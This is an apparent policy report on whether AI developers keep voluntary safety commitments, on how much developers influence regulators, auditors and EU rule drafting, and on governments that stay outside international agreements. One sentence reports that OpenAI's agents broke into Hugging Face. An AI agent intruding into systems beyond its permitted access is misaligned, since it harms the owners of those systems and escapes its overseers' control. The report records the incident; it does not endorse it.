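In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

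Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator required, so leaks and press reports did not count.

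| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-test models before release (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
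| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so many of these judgments must have been difficult. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

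Google's score for protecting model weights, one out of three (33%), shows how the rubric works. The three indicators are secure storage of the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. Google got the point for access because it had stated that access was limited to people with a business need. The researchers found no information about how it secured the weights of its Gemini models, and no clear sign of an insider-threat programme covering them.

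IBM scored zero on the same commitment. It sells security services of this kind to clients, but it had not clearly stated that it used them for its own models. Palantir scored three out of three by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer, so its higher score than Google's does not show that it protects model weights better.

Palantir's default points also explain why the paper gives two averages for this commitment. The average is 17% in the abstract, which counts Palantir as zero, and 22.9% in the results section, which gives it full marks. By either figure, companies showed less evidence of keeping this commitment than any other.

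The best-kept commitment was to mark AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies did not make models that produce either, and most of those got full marks automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%, still the highest score for any commitment.

The companies' average score across all 30 indicators was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%). Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

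Wang and colleagues mainly blame the design of the commitments. The wording was vague, and the government gave much the same list to companies with very different businesses. Nobody was assigned to monitor progress, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies could therefore decide for themselves that they had complied. Meta, for example, said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave it no credit because they counted only information that was not already public.

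They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as success, fit each company's role, and require public progress reports, perhaps after six months. The White House accord of September 2026 requires an outside auditor, but none of its published deadlines is for releasing the findings, so outsiders may have the same difficulty.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the original 16 signatories nine days after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

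About a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on a user's device. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same 12 companies, so the other eight had still not met the commitment.

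Two of the companies were still behind on their commitments in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published a framework. The index's reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one.

Some of the twelve frameworks lack the main things companies promised in Seoul. METR found that nine set capability thresholds and nine specified when the company would halt a release, but only eight did both: those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By that count, fewer than half of the 20 signatories had put the central promise into a published policy.

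*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the content of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

Most frameworks had almost nothing on how the company would look for dangers not listed in advance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Plans for preventing loss of control over a model were mostly descriptions of research the company hoped to do. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many of the most important promises, including those about pausing development, were qualified by phrases such as "may consider".

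The scoring criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by a group that included one of the paper's authors. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the gaps are therefore ones that at least one competitor has already begun to fill.

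### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. At the time, Google advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the release was experimental and that Google had already run safety tests. But days earlier Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

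Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager". On 28 April, Google published a 17-page version with the results of specific tests. In it, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

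In an August letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat any public release as deployment, set a timetable for safety reports and name its testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. In April, it had told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate".

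The company then told TIME that it had given the model to the British institute only after the release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google violated the spirit of its commitment to assess risks before deployment, but Google said it had tested the model in advance, and the critics offered no evidence that it hadn't. There is a stronger case that Google broke its promise to explain "how, if at all" governments take part in assessing risks. Google did not answer direct questions about this in April and gave a clear answer only five months after the release. The promise has no deadline, so Google could say that it complied late, but such a late explanation is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

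The 2023 White House commitments also called for public reports, including safety evaluations, on models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as such a model, so it had little basis for arguing that the commitment did not apply.

Google's competitors also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch (TIME), and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" (Nolan). xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August. If a company can decide for itself whether a model is experimental or counts as frontier, it can also decide when its commitment applies.

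Wang and colleagues gave Google six points out of seven for public reporting, using evidence up to December 2024. Three months later, the company released its most capable model without a report. The score accurately described Google's reporting on earlier models but did not predict its reporting on the next one.

### Two indices

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers how developers build their models, what the models can do and how people use them, but not whether developers have kept any particular promise. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies submitted their own reports and the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

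The average transparency score rose 21 points between the first two editions, then fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. xAI and Midjourney scored only 14 each, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. They don't account for the whole fall, since the other eleven companies averaged only about 45. The drop does not prove that any particular developer became more secretive, because changes in the companies or questions covered can also move the average.

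The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher. They received about five times as many points on average as the rest for transparency about how they built their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, in which case their demands would influence companies more than a pledge to a government does.

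The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of conduct. Its Summer 2026 edition examined nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. Seven outside experts read public documents and the companies' survey answers, then gave letter grades. The institute averaged these grades on a scale with a maximum of 4.3.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
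|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Grades fell for four of the eight companies graded in both editions and rose for one. Some of the differences in letter grade reflect small differences in score. OpenAI was 0.02 points short of the 2.3 needed to keep its C+, and xAI was 0.05 points short of a D-.

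These grades reflect opinions about what a responsible company should do, and the Future of Life Institute let its reviewers decide how to weigh the evidence. The reviewers criticized companies for military work, which the White House and Seoul commitments do not prohibit, but they also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement ready.

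### Adherence to the EU Code

Outsiders have less evidence of whether companies follow the EU's Code of Practice, because companies send their model reports to the AI Office in confidence. The Future of Life Institute provides some indirect evidence, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. The reviewers thought these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

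These updates are hard to attribute to the Code, because Meta and xAI also improved their documents without signing all of it. California's law is at least as likely to explain those two companies' improvements.

Mistral signed the whole Code and then came last in the index. It may have given the AI Office a framework that outsiders have never seen, or it may have done very little. Only the AI Office can determine which is true. The index cannot be used to tell, and its evidence ends two months before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

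### What a compliance score measures

Most of these scores measure what a company has disclosed, which may differ from what it does. IBM may protect its model weights well without saying so. Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but until it published something, an outsider scoring companies on safety reports would have had to score it the same as one that had run no tests. It is also sensible for companies to withhold some information, since a detailed description of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them.

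Scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Stelling and colleagues likewise assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, and acknowledge that a company's practice may differ. A company with well-written policies but careless safety practices could therefore score quite well in both studies.

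The rubrics also set very different standards. Anthropic got 80% for its White House commitments, 34% from Stelling and colleagues, and a B- and a C+ from the two groups that used letter grades. It ranked first or second each time, so the studies are fairly consistent about which company has the best public record, but not about how good that record is. A minister who hears that a developer scored 80% should ask where it lost marks and whether a full score would have made the model safe.

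A company can also improve its compliance by promising less. If it removes a pledge to pause, a reviewer who checks its conduct against the current version of its framework will find no violation. Reviewers therefore need to keep the old versions and score the changes as well.

### Whether the promises changed anything

None of these studies separates the effect of a commitment from what companies would have done without it. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. But signing early may have made little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. That group also included most of the largest developers, which could afford safety teams and people to write about their work.

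The dates of the Seoul frameworks are better evidence that a promise had some effect. METR had three frameworks to compare in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025. More than half of the twelve came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so companies published most of them within a few weeks of the Seoul deadline. The deadline probably prompted some companies to write frameworks they would otherwise have delayed or never written.

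The deadline may not be why companies published frameworks, because the EU was drafting its Code at the same time and companies could see that they would soon need a framework anyway. It also had no visible effect on eight of the signatories. Z.ai signed in Seoul, while its Chinese competitors Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and by June 2026 none of the three had published a framework. A published framework also does not show that the company made different decisions about its models.

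A better study would record what each company was doing when it signed, then compare later changes with those at similar companies that did not sign. The six companies in the White House accord could make this possible by listing which of the required controls they already had in September 2026. Without such a list, a control that a company had used for years could be presented next February as proof that the accord had worked.

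## Company influence over the rules and the evidence

Outsiders who check a developer's promises mostly have to rely on what the developer publishes. Public bodies with legal powers have the same problem to a lesser degree, because developers hold most of the evidence about their models, employ most of the people who can interpret it, and helped write the rules that officials apply to it.

### Evidence that the developer controls

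In April 2026 Britain's testing institute, which has no legal powers, was already testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The EU's AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to the same model, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Anthropic had offered it to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In September 2026, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* reported that the EU had got access to the company's strongest model.

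Anthropic broke no rule by making the EU wait, because the AI Office could not compel access until 2 August. Anthropic also had a sensible reason to be careful about who received a model that can break into computer networks. But a company still decided which government was ready to examine its product.

An AI Office official said in March that larger companies had also hesitated to share routine information, including a summary of training data that the law already required, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

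Even a regulator with all of a developer's documents may not see the choices behind them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The choice of when to stop can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 3% of attempts. A developer that stops after ten attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no success (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). After 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. If no attempt succeeded, the developer could truthfully report that the model "did not succeed in testing" without revealing how many attempts it made.

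More documentation from the developer would not necessarily solve this. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI regulation, treats the amount of documentation a company produces and outsiders' ability to check it as separate quantities, and a rule can increase the documentation without affecting the ability to check it. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of testing decisions, which would make those decisions visible without dictating them. Regulators could also borrow from medicine, where researchers register clinical trials in advance so that others notice when results are never published.

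Security and trade secrets are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a regulator that is bound to confidentiality and has secure computers. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. The AI Office has asked for expert advice on embedded evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on the subject.

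### Officials and engineers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. The table compares the Office with the British institute, using those figures, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the research budget published by Britain's science department (DSIT, 2025).

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
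|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 in 2026, over 40 in the safety unit | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at launch; £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Whom it can hire | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical roles |
| Main task | Enforcing a law, with over 100 responsibilities | Research and testing, with no law to enforce |

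The funding figures cover different periods, so they allow only a rough comparison of the two bodies. Britain's lead may also shrink, because its institute's budget stays flat until 2030 while inflation reduces its value.

Neither body can match developers' pay. Recent AI Office vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Recruitment also takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that pressure to balance nationalities has made posts harder to fill, including senior ones. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

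Pour Demain, a European think tank, found the EU AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of today's safety unit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already asked for 200 people in the compliance and safety units. In May 2026, he and four colleagues from other political groups warned the Commission that its staffing plans did not match the work ahead.

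That summer, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may not be extra testers for frontier models. A Council of the EU document gives the Commission's estimate that the Office would need 53 more full-time staff for a different job, supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The Commission could fill 15 of those posts by moving people internally, which leaves 38. If these are the same posts, the new staff came with new duties, and the Office still has too few people to test frontier models.

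A regulator needs fewer engineers than the companies it regulates, because checking a safety argument takes fewer people than building a model. The AI Office has made some good hires, including from Google and the British institute. It can consult its Scientific Panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. It also planned to spend €9.08 million on outside technical help to assess model risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. But the Office still needs permanent staff who can judge whether a contractor's work is any good.

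### How the EU Code changed between drafts

Developers had better access to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice than most other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half the invitation list.

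The other 350 or so organisations could not attend those workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the minutes. In the large meetings, they submitted questions through an app and voted on which ones to ask. They could not unmute themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Campaigners got their own workshop after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

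Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Both accounts can be right, since the companies were a small minority in the plenaries but had the chairs' attention outside them.

The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer of a powerful model would have to assess. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for this to become optional, according to lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft, from March 2025, made it optional, requiring developers to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The final Code does not include discrimination among its four named risks, although developers must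 still consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

The drafters could give a respectable legal reason for the change, although the sequence looks bad. Both conditions echo the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and discrimination is arguably not specific to the most capable models, since a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition expressly covers harm to fundamental rights, and a widely used model can spread a bias much further than a small one. The chairs presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a significant advance on the second and invited further comments. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that the drafts were weakening it (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)).

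The final Code normally requires outside evaluation, although a non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had also resisted this. But the final text replaced the whistleblower provisions in earlier drafts with a reference to existing EU law, as Soder and Prović note.

The influence of consultants is harder to assess. The Commission hired three consultancies to support the drafting, and all had commercial ties to large technology companies. The lead firm, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the project. According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, campaigners took this to the EU's Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Much depends on what the consultants did. Logistical work such as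 booking rooms is harmless, but the investigators' sources said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, and summaries can omit points made in the comments.

The companies' other channel of influence was the threat not to sign the Code. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that once some in Brussels measured the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, those companies could bargain with their signatures. They also report that a few leading American firms had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of drafting. The US government added pressure with a letter opposing the Code (Euronews, 2025).

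### Capture or consultation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define regulatory capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A company can get what it asked for without this happening. For example, a developer that points out that a proposed test cannot run on its hardware is giving useful advice, even if dropping the test also saves it money. In legitimate consultation, officials hear such arguments, let others answer them, and decide for reasons they can defend in public.

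Researchers can try to tell the two apart by comparing lobbying papers with official texts, as LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* does for a later package of EU proposals. Matching text shows possible influence, but officials may have accepted a good argument or reached the same view themselves. A fairer test would be to list every request from companies and from campaigners, count how many the drafters accepted from each group, and check whether the drafters gave reasons. If companies won most disputes, including those where independent specialists thought the companies were wrong, and the drafters recorded no reasons, capture would be the better explanation. Minutes of the closed workshops would help to settle the question.

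The evidence firmly supports the claim that access was unequal, and it shows that at least one important change matched a joint request. It does not establish that companies captured the Code as a whole. A technology trade association complained on its blog, Project DISCO, that the drafting had gone off track and ignored what lawmakers had agreed. This is weak evidence against capture by itself, because lobbyists have reason to complain even about rules they can accept. Benifei's reaction is stronger evidence. He signed the letter of protest in March, but in July he and a fellow member welcomed the final text as a compromise that gave a first level of protection, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

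### Auditors whom the developer pays

Under the White House accord, each of the six companies picks its own external auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, so an auditor who reports unfavorable findings risks losing a client.

Financial auditors have worked under the same arrangement for more than a century, with mixed results. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then created a public board to inspect audit firms, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required independent directors to choose the auditor, but companies still pay the fee. Scandals have continued. The German payments company Wirecard failed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing from accounts that EY had approved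 for years.

AI auditing starts with fewer protections than accounting had before Enron. Accountants apply common standards, while under the accord an AI auditor checks only whether a company's own controls work as the company intended. AI evaluators also depend more on each customer. One with six possible customers may not survive losing two, whereas an accounting firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one. The main protection is the evaluators' concern for their reputation, since an audit from a firm nobody trusts is of little use to the developer. That gives them a reason to be honest, though it works best when outsiders can later find out that an auditor was wrong.

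### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation is a warning about letting a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking while the regulator keeps formal authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated certification work in this way. After two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

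In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development so it could also act at low speeds. Some FAA officials who needed to know about this change were unaware of it. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the change, and the FAA left the software out of its report on pilot training. Congressional investigators also found pressure on the employees who checked Boeing's work for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure.

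Two of these failures could easily happen in AI. A developer may change a model after the main safety tests, and the staff who judge its risks work for managers who have a launch date to meet. AI regulators are also in a weaker position than the FAA was, because the FAA had detailed technical standards and could refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas the AI Office does not certify models. In 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees but required it to approve each of them. Congress also set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. A similar rule for the people who sign a developer's risk assessment would add little burden.

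### What close involvement achieves

Working closely with companies has practical benefits for regulators. British and American testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's products that the company fixed quickly, partly because the engineers on both sides already knew each other. Companies can also tell drafters which rules will not work. For example, an official who has never run a training cluster might require a full evaluation every week, without knowing that each evaluation takes three weeks.

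The strongest argument for involving companies is that governments need their cooperation to get access to models. No law entitles Britain's institute to see an unreleased model, yet it was testing Mythos while the AI Office waited for access. The EU also needed the companies' cooperation when it let developers into special workshops. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the big companies refused to sign it.

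These benefits require companies to participate, but companies don't need the final say. Developers could give technical advice at the start, with published minutes, and leave the final round to the drafters. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, the Commission did nearly the reverse in 2025 when it showed the late text to the few companies with the most to gain from changing it.

### Remedies and their costs

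Public funding would let evaluators report bad results without losing income. The money could come from a levy on developers rather than from taxpayers. The law would have to fix the levy in advance so that no company could reduce it after an unwelcome finding. However, public pay scales could make evaluators as hard to hire as officials.

**Random assignment** has unusually good evidence behind it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so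 random assignment may not explain the whole effect. Random assignment would also be harder to apply to frontier AI, where only a handful of groups can do the work and a new one needs time to learn a developer's systems.

A regulator could license auditors, set minimum standards of skill and independence, and withdraw the licences of auditors who ignored problems. But strict requirements could shut out small non-profits and leave the work to large consultancies that sell other services to the same developers. Companies would also lobby over the licensing criteria.

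Legal access rights would stop developers from choosing which governments may test their models. The EU now has such rights in law, but to use them it needs skilled staff and computers secure enough to hold a dangerous model, since every additional copy is another target for thieves.

**Liability** would make developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to look for problems even when no official is watching. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, partly by forcing companies to disclose evidence. Nemitz and Oueslati expect American courts to treat a refusal to follow the EU Code as a possible sign of negligence, which would give the Code some force outside Europe. But lawyers worried about lawsuits may tell engineers to write less down. Liability would also deter catastrophes less effectively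 than ordinary harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

The cheapest of these changes would be to have a public body choose the auditor and set the fee, while developers keep paying for the audits. This would need no new laboratory and few extra officials, and it would remove the auditor's main reason to please the client. The White House accord leaves both decisions to the companies.

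## Governments and companies that stay outside agreements

Even a public body that chose the auditors and set their fees could send them only to companies under its authority. The United States, home to most leading developers, has stayed out of several international texts on AI, and so have China and some of the largest companies. A government can also stop its developers from cooperating with other countries, as Britain found in September 2026.

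### What a home government can do

A home government can prosecute a developer's managers, restrict its exports and cancel its public contracts. It often doesn't need to, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill will usually agree to an informal request.

In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration had begun deciding who could use the newest American models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which organisations got their strongest cybersecurity models, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Those partner lists now required government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). CNBC also reported, in a story republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had asked OpenAI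 to restrict the release of GPT-5.6.

A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' AI releases, and the White House calls participation voluntary. Both statements may describe the same arrangement, in which officials control access without formally approving releases because companies always ask first and always follow the answer.

### The request about Britain's testing institute

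On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. A senior official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

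The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software can also find them in American government systems, and officials would want to repair those first. But AISI often gets a model only days before its public release, so even a short American review could take up all of that time. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, President Trump objected more broadly that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. That objection applies poorly to AISI, which is an agency of one allied government and cannot give a developer orders.

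On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that, according to the report, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes for the change, which covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some parts of this story are much better sourced than others. Politico's report on the White House request relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says the request may also have affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

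| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The White House made the request | Politico's two sources; a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg a day later | Strong |
| It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico alone | Moderate |
| AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic said only US organisations had the model; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access | Strong |
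| Anthropic withheld it because of the request | Politico wrote that the company "appears" to have agreed; Anthropic declined to comment | Moderate |
| The request affected the three other models | Kelly's reading of Politico; the companies had launched all three on 22 September, two days before the story | Weak |
| The administration reversed the decision | The Telegraph alone; The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented | Moderate at the time |

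Later events support the report of a reversal. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so at least one of the companies was sharing unreleased models again within about a month.

AISI therefore needs permission from the developer and, in practice, from the US government to see an unreleased American model. The EU's legal right to demand access removes only the need for the developer's permission. If the AI Office ordered a company to hand over a model and the White House told it not to, the company would have to disobey one of them, and most of its staff and offices are in the United States.

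### A reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

The American government once required AI developers to report to it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their training plans, how they protected model parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

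In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A president can cancel an executive order alone, but repealing a statute takes a vote in the legislature. A foreign government that planned its own oversight around American reports in 2024 would have lost its source within months. California's SB 53 is harder to undo because it is a statute, although Congress could still override it. The reporting demand that the White House's AI task force made in October 2026 has an even weaker basis than Biden's order, because it relies on a voluntary agreement.

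### Who refused to sign, and why

Governments have refused to sign international AI agreements since at least the Paris summit of February 2025, where 61 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, as IT Pro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports. Vice President JD Vance argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Britain objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security.

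Several of the biggest AI powers, including India, were also absent from the leaders' September 2026 call for mandatory testing, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Agreement | Notable absentees | Reason they gave | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD company reports, from February 2025 | Meta, xAI | None known | Not eligible, since China has not adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI |
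| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Meta | Legal uncertainty, and demands beyond the AI Act | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | All developers outside the US | None needed; it was an accord with American companies | None took part |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | The US and China; Google and Meta | None reported | None signed |

Neither Stanciuc nor Scott reports why the four absentees from the Paris Call stayed out. The American reason is the easiest to guess, because Trump has argued that developers should largely police themselves, and the declaration calls for oversight by national authorities. China's reason is harder to guess, since its government accepted both the Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 Paris statement. One difference is that those texts were less demanding than the Paris Call, for example on publishing evaluation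 results.

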